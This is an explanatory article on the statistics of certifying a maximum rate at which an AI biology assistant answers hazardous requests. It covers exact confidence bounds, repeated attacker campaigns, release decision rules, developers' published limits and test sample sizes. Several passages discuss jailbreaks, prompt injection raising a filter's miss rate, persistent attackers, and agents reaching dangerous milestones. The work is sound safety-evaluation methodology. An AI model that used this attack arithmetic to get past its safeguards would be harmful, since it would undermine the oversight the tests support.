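| Normal approximation | 0% | Nothing useful after a clean test |

**The normal approximation** is the "plus or minus" formula of introductory textbooks. Its upper bound is the observed rate plus a multiple of the standard error, which is itself calculated from the observed rate. When the observed rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the upper bound is zero no matter how many trials were run. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns clinical researchers that the usual approximate methods cannot be applied when a study finds no adverse events.

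**Wilson's method** still uses the normal curve, but calculates the standard error from the candidate true rate. After a test with no failures, the bound is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. This bound is slightly too low because the normal curve fits poorly when the count is usually zero, one or two. For 299 requests the bound is 0.9%, but an assistant with that true rate would have no failures almost 7% of the time, not 5%.

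Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, recommend Wilson's method for general use but report a larger shortfall in coverage. With 100 trials and a true rate of about 0.2%, the two-sided 95% interval contains the true rate only 83.8% of the time, and larger samples don't remove the problem. This happens because the interval's lower end rises above the true rate as soon as one failure appears. The assistant's one-sided upper bound has no lower end, so only the smaller shortfall applies to it.

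**Hoeffding's inequality** adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) to the observed rate. It holds for the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1, so it would still work if the judge graded each answer's harmfulness on a scale. The bound is loose here because the margin allows for scores that vary as widely as possible, whereas outcomes that are nearly always clean hardly vary. The margin also shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the developer would need almost 15,000 clean trials to get the bound below 1%. Dong and Shinnou, who offer both bounds, consider Clopper–Pearson generally preferable when the sample is small.

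**Bayesian methods** start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the true rate before the test, and update it with the results. The updated distribution is called the posterior, and the bound is the rate below which 95% of its probability lies. For anyone who accepts the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, puts half of its probability on rates above 50% and is concentrated near 0 and 1. A test with no failures eliminates the part near 1 and leaves the part near 0, which is why the bound is low.

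The Jeffreys bound does not have 95% coverage at every true rate. It would fall below 1% after about 190 clean trials, but an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 15% chance of completing that many without an unsafe pass, three times the 5% the developer declared. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so a rate between 90% and 91% is as likely as one between 0% and 1%. It gives a bound of 0.99% for the 299 trials, almost the same as the exact bound. The popular misreading of the exact bound is therefore about right numerically for someone who held that prior before the test.

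### The objection that exact bounds are too cautious

Because the number of failures is a whole number, the exact bound can't be too low in exactly 5% of tests at every true rate. With 299 trials, it is too low about 5% of the time at a true rate of 1%, but only 1.1% of the time at a true rate of 1.5%. At a true rate of 0.5% it is never too low, because even a test with no failures gives a bound of 0.997%.

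Agresti and Coull consider this a serious defect. They calculated how often two-sided 95% intervals contain the true rate, averaging over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 trials, the average was 96.5% for the exact interval and 95.1% for Wilson's. They think most practitioners understand confidence as average performance, so they prefer a method whose coverage is close to 95% on average to one whose coverage never falls below 95%.

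*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives the usual defence of exact intervals, that their coverage never falls below the stated level, and adds that some regulators require them for this reason. It also acknowledges a trade-off, but for the assistant the guarantee is worth having and has little downside. A limit on catastrophic requests has to hold for the particular assistant under test, and a good average over other assistants does not help if this one's rate is one where the method performs badly. Rates below 1% also make up only 1% of an average spread evenly over all rates, so Agresti and Coull's figure barely reflects how the method performs at the rates that matter here.

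The exact bound is only slightly conservative at the limit itself. An assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 4.95% chance of handling 299 requests without a failure, just under the 5% that the developer declared. Wilson's bound would fall below 1% after 268 requests without a failure, so the exact bound requires 31 more.

Combining several bounds makes the result too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5% when probabilities are combined. Suppose the assistant's test covers two equally common themes with 150 clean trials each. Each theme has a bound of 1.98%, and so does their average. Treating the 300 trials as one test of the whole mix gives 0.99%. The developer should calculate the bound directly for the rate that the limit applies to.

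### The objection that the bound leaves out prior knowledge

Winkler and colleagues object that the exact bound ignores everything people knew before the test. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's risk, although nobody had reason to think the new agent was that much worse.

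Default priors don't solve the problem. For the same 167 patients, the uniform prior gives a bound of about 1.8% and the Jeffreys prior about 1.1%, and other priors that statisticians call "noninformative" can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use an informative prior and state it openly, which they call being candid instead of conservative. They take the old agent's 0.15% as the expected risk and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution fitted to those two judgements carries as much information as 28 earlier patients. After the 167 patients without an event, the bound is 0.11%.

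The distribution fitted to these two moderate-sounding judgements puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million, even though the drug's predecessor harmed 1.5 patients in a thousand. Few radiologists would endorse that belief if they saw it, and much of the drop from 1.8% to 0.11% depends on it. Winkler and colleagues vary the strength of their prior, and the bound stays below 0.4% throughout, but every prior they try is a beta distribution with an expected risk of 0.15%.

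A strong enough prior can give a low bound without any test. A developer whose beliefs about the biology assistant follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 299 has a 95% bound of 0.997% before sending any requests. Those beliefs might be reasonable if, say, an earlier version had done well on a similar test. But a regulator who wants evidence that doesn't rest on the developer's opinion has good reason to ask for the exact bound. Eddings suggests another way to leave priors out, by reporting how likely the data would be at each possible rate. After a test with no failures, the result is one-twentieth as likely at the exact 95% bound as at a rate of zero.

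Winkler replies that somebody usually has to make a decision, and they need a probability to make it. He wants experimenters to publish a prior and a posterior with their results, and to show how much the conclusions change under other reasonable priors. The biology assistant's developer could do this and also report the exact bound. The bound would determine whether the assistant passes, since the developer declared the limit in terms of that bound. The posterior would help anyone deciding how much monitoring the assistant needs after release.

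## How to choose the largest unsafe-pass rate to accept

The biology assistant's developer can use the exact bound to check whether a test result supports a 1% limit, but not whether 1% was a sensible limit to declare. A developer can derive a limit from the harm that unsafe passes would do in a year, from the number of times an attacker would try, or from how bad it would be to release an unsafe system compared with delaying a safe one. Each method depends on at least one number that nobody knows well, and the resulting limits can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

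### Working back from a year's harm

The expected number of unsafe passes in a year is the number of hazardous attempts multiplied by the unsafe-pass rate. If people send the general-access assistant 2,000 requests from the highest-risk stratum in a year, a rate of 1% gives 20 expected unsafe passes. The actual number would be between about 12 and 29 in 95% of years.

To derive a limit, the developer reverses the calculation. If it would tolerate two expected unsafe passes a year, the limit is 2 in 2,000, or 0.1%. Deciding how many to tolerate is hard because it depends on how often a harmful answer leads to actual harm. Most people who get one presumably lack the materials, the skill or the intention to use it. Suppose experts estimate that one unsafe pass in 1,000 would contribute to a mass-casualty event, and the developer accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of such an event each year. It can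 then allow one expected unsafe pass a year, so the limit is 0.05%. If the experts' estimate were one in 100, the limit would be 0.005%.

The law offers only partial help with these inputs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as quoted in a safety framework by Grok developer xAI (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as any "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition gives no probability, so a developer could take the event from the statute but would have to choose the acceptable probability itself.

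The number of attempts is also uncertain. The developer has to forecast it before release, and after release can count only the attempts it detects. A published jailbreak could raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

The rate may also change during the year. The July 2026 repeat of BioTIER showed that refusals of hazardous prompts can change after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' scores barely moved between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. A yearly harm budget therefore requires repeated tests.

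### Attackers who try again

The harm calculation gives the same result for 20 unsafe passes whether 2,000 people tried once each or 20 people tried 100 times each. In the first case, 1% of the people get a harmful answer. In the second, if each try succeeds independently with probability 1%, a person fails all 100 times with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, so each person has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

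A developer worried about persistent attackers should therefore start by setting a limit for a whole campaign, meaning all the tries one attacker makes towards one goal. If the chance that at least one of B tries succeeds must not exceed C, the limit per request is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/B).

| Tries in the campaign | Limit per request if campaign risk may be 1% | If it may be 10% | If it may be 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
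| 10 | 0.10% | 1.05% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.010% | 0.11% | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010% | 0.011% | 0.069% |

The developer has some control over the number of tries. Suppose it suspends any account after five blocked requests from the highest-risk stratum. At a rate of 1%, an attacker with one account has a 4.9% chance of getting a harmful answer before the suspension. The biology assistant's developer considers that acceptable, so it declares its 1% limit. This reasoning fails if attackers can easily open new accounts, because 20 accounts would give them 100 tries again.

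The formula also assumes that tries are independent, so its estimate of campaign risk could be too high or too low. If the assistant always helps with 1% of attackers' goals and always refuses the rest, however attackers phrase them, repetition doesn't help and only 1% of campaigns succeed. If attackers learn from each refusal, their later tries are more likely to work than their first, and the risk over 100 tries could be well above 63%.

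Testing whole campaigns avoids this assumption because the result does not depend on how tries within a campaign relate to one another. If 29 independent campaigns of 100 tries each all fail, the upper bound on the campaign success rate is just under 10% at 95% confidence. That takes 2,900 requests, about as many as the 2,844 clean single requests needed to support the corresponding limit of 0.11% per request. However, the testers have to be as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

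### When the attacker needs several answers

Some harmful projects require several answers, which helps the defender. Suppose an attacker needs four in sequence and has 100 tries, each with an independent 1% chance of success. If a refusal uses up a try but the attacker keeps the earlier answers, the chance of getting all four is 1.8%. If every refusal sends the attacker back to the first request, the chance is about one in a million.

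Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study the same difference for AI agents that might carry out a dangerous task themselves. Evaluators often divide such a task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state at each one. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used this record to limit the chance of an agent completing the whole task in deployment to 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They calculated how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the agent could make before the record no longer supported that limit.

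The answer is 169 attempts if every failure restarts the task, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The calculation has three steps:

1. Forty clean trials still have a 2.5% chance of occurring if the success rate at each milestone is 8.8%, because 0.912^40 is about 0.025. Among all sets of rates that give the clean record at least this chance, equal rates make four successes in a row most likely, with a probability of 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.
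2. If every failure restarts the task, the agent needs four successes in a row. In 169 attempts there are 166 places where such a run could begin. Multiplying 166 by the probability of a run gives just under 1%.
3. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, in a row or not. Ten attempts offer 210 ways to choose which four succeed, but only seven places for an unbroken run of four. The chance of completing the task is about 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with eleven.

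The figure of 169 is slightly cautious because step 2 counts overlapping possibilities more than once. A computer-assisted proof raises it to 185.

The gap widens for longer campaigns. When successes are rare and a task has four milestones, the risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts if failures restart the task, but with the fourth power of that number if the agent keeps its progress. For a limit of one in 10,000 over a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that evaluators would need about 1,200 clean trials if failures restart the task and 16 million if they don't.

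Both results depend on the transport assumption, which requires that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is no higher than its chance from the prepared state in the test, whatever has already happened in the campaign. The milestone tests do not check this assumption. It could fail if the agent improves with practice or reaches a milestone in a better position than the one the evaluators prepared. The model also excludes skipped milestones and alternative routes to the goal.

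The assumption can also fail when successes share a cause. Suppose 1% of the biology assistant's attackers know a jailbreak that works on every request, and nobody else gets through. The unsafe-pass rate is then 1%. Of the attackers who need four answers, 1% get them in four tries, compared with one in 100 million if tries were independent. For an attacker who needs only one answer, the same dependence lowers the risk over 100 tries from 63% to 1%.

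For a chatbot, it is usually more realistic to assume that users keep their progress after a refusal. Someone who has saved three useful answers still has them after a fourth request fails, even if the developer suspends the account. The developer should therefore not use the restart figure to justify a looser limit.

### Weighing a wrong release against a needless delay

Kaur approaches the release decision by comparing two possible mistakes. A developer can release a system that is unsafe or delay one that was good enough. The **loss ratio** is the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second. Her rule combines it with a belief about the system before the test:

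1. Choose two rates to compare. In Kaur's main example, an unsafe system has a rate of 1% and an acceptable one has half that, 0.5%.
2. State the **prior odds**, which are the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable. Even odds are 1.
3. Calculate the **likelihood ratio** of the test result, which is the result's probability if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For n clean trials, it is (0.99/0.995)^n.
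4. Multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after the test.
5. Release the system if the updated odds are no greater than 1 divided by the loss ratio. At that point, the expected loss from release is no greater than the expected loss from delay.

Steps 4 and 5 together give the largest likelihood ratio that justifies release:

threshold = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

In the earlier calculation, 299 clean trials were just enough to bring the upper bound below 1%. The likelihood ratio for that result is 0.22, so it is 22% as likely from the unsafe system as from the acceptable one. Starting from even odds, this leaves an 18% probability that the system is unsafe. A regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay would not accept that. The likelihood ratio would have to fall to 1/100, which takes 915 clean trials. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%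 and the acceptable rate 0.05%, it takes 9,204.

Kaur's formula takes the unsafe rate as an input, so someone must propose a limit before the formula can give the strength of evidence required for it. But a developer with a fixed number of trials can use the formula to find the lowest limit worth proposing. With 2,000 clean trials, a threshold of 1/100 and the same two-to-one comparison, that limit is about 0.46%.

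The loss ratio affects the sample size much less than the limit does. Raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of clean trials required, from 915 to 1,829, whereas dividing the limit by ten requires ten times as many. People who disagree about how much worse a catastrophe is than a delay may therefore still roughly agree on the sample size if they agree on the limit.

Prior odds are harder to defend to a sceptic. Someone who puts the chance that the biology assistant is unsafe at 10% needs 478 clean trials, while someone who puts it at 90% needs 1,351. A developer and a regulator with different priors could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same clean test of 915 requests without either making a mistake.

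The choice of acceptable rate also affects the required sample size. Comparing 1% with zero instead of with 0.5% reduces it from 915 to 459, because a clean test separates 1% from zero more easily. The true rate might also be 0.7%, or 5%, and comparing only two rates does not establish how the developer should treat such cases.

In this framework, test results that include an unsafe pass can still be evidence against the system being unsafe. One unsafe pass in 520 trials gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.15, because a system with a 1% rate would usually have produced more. But each unsafe pass roughly doubles the ratio, so after one, the regulator with a threshold of 1/100 would need 138 extra clean trials to make up for it.

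The value of a clean result also depends on how well the test distinguishes unsafe systems from acceptable ones. Kaur gives an example in which a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of one-ninth, and three independent failures are enough to reach the threshold of 1/100. If the campaign would break the acceptable system 85% of the time, 12 failures would be needed. Kaur recommends measuring the break rate for unsafe systems on a reference model already known to be unsafe. She says developers routinely build such models but almost never use them to report this rate. The break rate for acceptable systems is harder to measure because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

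### Limits that developers and officials declare

Public limits on unsafe passes are rare. xAI (2025) set a clear one in August 2025, when it required, as a condition of deployment, that its system answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. xAI kept this condition in its December framework but dropped it from the framework that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). The company now says it compares risks with tiers and adds safety margins, but the framework gives no numbers for either.

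xAI's limit of one in 20 was loose, because at a rate of 5% an attacker with 14 independent tries is more likely than not to get at least one harmful answer. xAI also gave no confidence level, so a model that answered two of 50 queries would have met the condition. Its observed rate would be 4%, but the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 12%.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that xAI did not say whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. That could have decided whether a model met the limit. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the input filter misses 3% of restricted biology queries, which is below the 5% limit. When the query includes a prompt injection (text designed to override the system's instructions), it misses 20%, four times the limit. The filter is only one safeguard, so these figures are not the rate at which the whole system answers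 such queries.

Rounding can hide whether a system meets a strict limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports violation rates from 0.00 to 0.02 for harmful chat requests, depending on the attack. A rate reported as 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%, which is half the biology assistant's limit.

Other developers publish thresholds for a model's capability rather than its unsafe-pass rate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI uses an indicative threshold of 80% on a test of biological risk knowledge to help decide whether a model has high capability. Its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might conceal.

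OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and that its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of the earlier Fable 5.1, with about 40% fewer biology blocks in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Readers can't derive a maximum unsafe-pass rate for Fable 5.2 from this comparison unless they know the rate for Fable 5.1. On misalignment, a different risk, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

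The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring declared limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who sign it must compare their risk estimates with predefined, measurable risk tiers. But the developers define the tiers themselves, in terms of what a model can do, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that developers may express probability and severity in numbers or words. The code is also voluntary, according to its chairs' statement on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

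METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a template for companies that follow the code. In its example of an unacceptable tier for cyberattacks, a model can independently carry out attacks as large and sophisticated as a state's, for no more than human experts would cost. A developer could comply with a tier like this without declaring an unsafe-pass rate. Similarly, in Kaur's view, the testing programmes of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Anthropic deal more directly with whether safety carries over to new kinds of attack than with whether the samples are large enough.

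Even without a declared limit, outsiders could calculate an upper bound if developers published exact counts. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents dated from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one measured outcome with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another. Newer system cards may be better, but the review does not cover them.

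Developers also seldom say in advance what result would change their minds. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about the model's capabilities. Under the reporting standard they used, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developers should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and how uncertain the results are. The standard covers tests of capability rather than safeguards, but if developers stated the same two things when reporting an unsafe-pass rate, they would be making a claim that a test could refute.

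### Whether any rate above zero is acceptable

People may object to accepting any unsafe-pass rate above zero when the harm is catastrophic. If an answer could help someone kill thousands of people, a limit of 1% seems to allow the developer to let through one in a hundred such requests. On this view, some harms are too serious to trade against a product's usefulness.

No test can show that a rate is zero, and Kaur shows that very low rates pose the same problem. If the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, a clean test of 100,000 trials cannot even halve the odds that a system is unsafe. For harms in that range, she wants the field to require other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

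Her decision rule leads to a similar result. If a wrong release is infinitely worse than a delay, the threshold is zero and no number of clean trials justifies release. The developer could then offer only a system that is certain to block everything in the stratum, or no system at all. Someone who holds the objection might coherently accept that conclusion for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it is an argument for withholding the model or removing the capability. A released model will have some unsafe-pass rate even if nobody sets a limit, and without a limit nobody can say when that rate is too high.

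A developer that sets a limit can also still fix the failures it knows about. The biology assistant's developer can declare 1% and fix the cause of every unsafe pass it finds, as long as it tests the repaired version on new requests.

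## How many hazardous requests the test needs

With the limit set at 1%, the developer can calculate the size of the test before anyone writes a request for it. If the developer will accept only a clean test, the earlier formula for the bound gives the answer when solved for the number of trials, n. For a limit L and a confidence level c,

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − L)

and the developer rounds up to the next whole number.

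| Limit | Clean trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many requests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number by only about half. Kaur also arrives at 299 requests for a 1% limit and points out that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is already large enough for that. AdvBench has about a sixth of the prompts needed for a 0.1% limit.

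These counts assume independent trials and error-free grading. The test needs more requests if they resemble one another or if the grading contains errors.

### The cost of demanding zero failures

A test of 299 requests with no failures allowed will often reject assistants that are well within the limit. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the limit, passes the test with probability 0.998^299, or 55%, so the developer would reject it almost half the time by chance. To pass nine times out of ten, an assistant would need a true rate below 0.035%, or about one unsafe pass in 2,800 requests.

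The remedy is to allow a few failures and test more requests to compensate. For k allowed failures, the developer needs the smallest n at which an assistant with a true unsafe-pass rate exactly at the 1% limit would have k or fewer unsafe passes no more than 5% of the time. This gives 473 requests for one allowed failure, 628 for two, 773 for three and 1,049 for five. The table shows the probability of passing under each design.

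| True unsafe-pass rate | 299 trials, none allowed | 473 trials, one allowed | 628 trials, two allowed | 773 trials, three allowed | 1,049 trials, five allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 59% | 71% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% | 46% | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

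The bottom two rows show that a test allowing two failures on catastrophic requests is still strict. Every design passes an assistant with an unsafe-pass rate of exactly 1% no more than 5% of the time, and the larger designs are less likely to pass anything worse. The extra requests give systems that should pass a better chance of doing so.

The number of requests worth including depends on how far the system's true unsafe-pass rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, the test needs roughly 1,940 requests, with 12 failures allowed, to give the system about an 80% chance of passing. In that case, it may be cheaper to improve the safeguard than to enlarge the test.

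Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, who plan tests of age-estimation software, accept that a test can legitimately allow a few failures, but they prefer to allow none. They find an allowance ambiguous because it can mean that the tester tolerates some real errors or expects some test items to be faulty, and nobody can tell afterwards which was meant. They also think zero suits their setting because testing there is cheap and easy to repeat. Neither condition holds for the biology assistant, since experts have to write its requests by hand, and repeating a test until it produces no failures invalidates the guarantee, as the arithmetic below shows. The developer can deal with the ambiguity by having experts remove faulty requests before the test.

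### Steps in designing the test

For the biology assistant, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Take the limit and confidence level already declared, which are 1% and 95%.
2. State the true rate that a system worth releasing should have. The developer believes it has fixed the causes of the two unsafe passes in the trial run, and hopes for 0.2%.
3. State how often a system with that rate should pass. The developer wants at least 80%.
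4. For zero allowed failures, then one, then two, find the smallest number of trials that keeps the passing probability at the limit to 5% or less.
5. Calculate the passing probability at 0.2% for each design, and stop at the first that reaches 80%. The values are 55%, 76% and 87%, so the test has 628 requests with two failures allowed.
6. Enlarge the test for similarity among requests and for grading errors.
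7. Write down the number of requests, the allowed failures, how the requests will be drawn, and what happens to runs that break. Then run the test once.

Step 2 is a guess, and the trial run is only weak evidence for it. At a true rate of 0.2%, two or more unsafe passes in 400 requests would happen 19% of the time, so the trial result is compatible with the rate the developer hopes for. But if the true rate is still the 0.5% observed in the trial, the assistant has only a 39% chance of passing. A wrong guess can lead to a failed test, but it does not raise the chance that an unsafe assistant passes.

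The developer also can't save money by adding 228 requests to the 400 from the trial run. It already knows that those 400 contain exactly two unsafe passes, so the assistant would pass the test if the new requests produced none. An assistant with an unsafe-pass rate of exactly 1% would produce none in 228 requests 10% of the time.

Zhu and Chang could not freely choose their number of trials. They had 20 components to test against a tolerance of 20%, with separate data for development and for the final test. Fourteen components with no failures would have been enough to meet the tolerance. One failure in 20 would have given an upper bound of 21.6%, so their rule in effect allowed none. A procedure with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have passed only 36% of the time. Theirs passed, but if it had not, the result would have been hard to interpret.

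### When the limit covers several strata

The developer declared one highest-risk stratum before the test, so the figures above need no correction. This holds even if milder strata are also tested, as long as the claim concerns only the declared stratum.

Suppose instead that the developer tests five strata with 299 requests each and decides afterwards which to call the highest-risk one. If the true rate is 1% in all five, there is a 22% chance that at least one has no unsafe passes, and the developer could pick that one. The usual protection is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the permitted error among the strata, as Dong and Shinnou divide it among their filter's settings. Each stratum then gets 1% instead of 5%, so the developer needs 459 requests per stratum with no unsafe passes, or 2,295 in total. The same correction applies if the developer publishes five separate bounds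 and wants 95% confidence that all five are right. A slightly sharper version for independent strata requires 457 requests each, a saving of only two per stratum.

The developer can divide the error unequally among the strata. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, face a similar problem when they run several detectors on one document to see whether an AI wrote it, and they give each check its own share of the permitted false alarms. For the assistant, a stratum whose requests are hard to write could have 3% and the other four 0.5% each. That stratum would then need 349 clean requests and the others 528 each. But the developer must fix the shares before the test. Mandap and colleagues show that running two independent checks and then giving the whole allowance to the more favourable one raises a 5% error rate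 to 9.75%.

A rule that releases the assistant only if every stratum passes needs no correction for multiple testing. If one stratum's rate is above the limit, that stratum passes its own test at most 5% of the time, so the whole set can't pass more often than that. Statisticians call this intersection-union testing. *CITE* (2026) uses it to certify which answer a language model gives most often, where the candidate answer has to beat every rival.

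That rule is an easy way to protect the public, but it makes the test hard for a developer to pass. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2% in each of five strata would pass all five tests only 5% of the time if each test used 299 requests and allowed no failures. With 628 requests and two allowed failures per stratum, it would pass all five 49% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need 1,049 requests and five allowed failures per stratum, or 5,245 requests in all. A developer who proposes many strata to look thorough should check this figure first.

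### Dividing a fixed budget between strata

**Neyman allocation**, survey statisticians' standard method for dividing a sample among strata, gives the most precise estimate of the average over all strata for a given total sample size. It makes each stratum's sample proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation within it (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

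Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of the overall estimate, which is the wrong target when the limit applies to one small stratum. In the earlier pool of 10,000 hazardous requests, 200 are in the highest-risk stratum. Suppose the developer expects an unsafe-pass rate of 1% there and 0.1% elsewhere, and has a budget of 1,000 requests. Proportional sampling would give the highest-risk stratum 20 requests, and Neyman allocation would give it 60. Even with no unsafe passes among those 60, the upper bound would be 4.9%, far above the limit.

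Recent methods for cheaper evaluation of language models have the same target. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a smaller model answer every question ten times, sorts the questions into five strata by how much the answers differ in meaning, and samples more heavily where the answers are inconsistent. This saves 22.9% of the labelling budget on average at equal precision. Each stratum's standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and the formula adds 0.75 to it, so no stratum is sampled more than about 1.7 times as densely as another. That is sensible for estimating an average, but it can't concentrate a test on the 2% of requests that matter most.

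Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, redraw the strata during the test. After each result, their algorithm regroups the questions by the scores so far, finds the group that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, and takes the next question from it. With this method, they needed 60% to 80% of the test data to estimate GPT-4o's overall average with the same accuracy.

For the biology assistant, the method would not reduce the number of requests needed. If the developer applied it to the highest-risk stratum alone and every answer was safe, they would need more than 13,000 requests to bring the margin of error down to 1% under Wang and colleagues' formula. The exact binomial bound requires 299 because, unlike that formula, it doesn't have to allow for graded scores.

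The guarantee is also in doubt. *CELEUS* (2026), a later method for the same task, notes that Cer-Eval's theory assumes groups fixed in advance, but its algorithm chooses them using the same results it then uses to calculate the margin. In a simulation designed to test this problem, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the promised 5%. Wang and colleagues saw no misses in their experiments, so the problem may not appear often, but someone certifying a limit on catastrophic requests needs a guarantee that also holds in cases like the simulated one.

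For the biology assistant, it makes sense to set aside the 628 requests for the highest-risk stratum first, then allocate the remaining budget using Neyman allocation or a related method.

### Kinds of failure that never appeared

A reviewer may worry less about the overall rate than about a particular weakness that the test missed. For example, if the testers found two unsafe passes, both through role-play, the reviewer may ask how common successful translation attacks could be, given that none occurred.

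Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this problem for ecologists and geneticists, who want to know how common a species or mutation could be if it never turned up in their samples. If there are M possible types, known in advance, then with 95% confidence every type that never appeared in n trials has a rate of at most

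ln(M / 0.05) / n

For one type, this is the rule of three. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 600 trials for 20 types and about 990 for 1,000 types. The number of trials rises slowly because it grows with the logarithm of the number of types.

Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the types that failed to appear removes the bound's guarantee, because the choice of types then depends on the results.

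After a test with no failures, the developer doesn't need this formula. The rate of any one kind of unsafe pass can't exceed the rate of all unsafe passes together, so 299 clean requests already put every kind below 1%, including kinds nobody has thought of. The formula becomes useful when the test has found failures. With 20 kinds, its upper bound is smaller than the overall one once there have been two or more failures.

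The problem is harder when nobody can list the types in advance, which is realistic for jailbreaks. Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful bound can then depend on the number of trials alone. Their bound also uses how many types appeared per trial, and it shrinks somewhat more slowly than 1/n. Neither the overall bound nor any of these covers attacks that the testers' requests leave out.

### Extending a test after a failure

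Suppose the developer had chosen 299 requests with no failures allowed, and one unsafe pass occurs. The table says that one failure in 473 is also a pass, so the developer runs another 174 requests, and they come out clean. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of passing an assistant at exactly 1%. Together they have more:

1. The first 299 requests are clean with probability 4.95%.
2. They contain exactly one unsafe pass with probability 14.96%, in which case the developer continues.
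3. The next 174 requests are clean with probability 17.4%, which adds 14.96% × 17.4%, or 2.6%.
4. The total is 7.6%, half as much again as the declared 5%.

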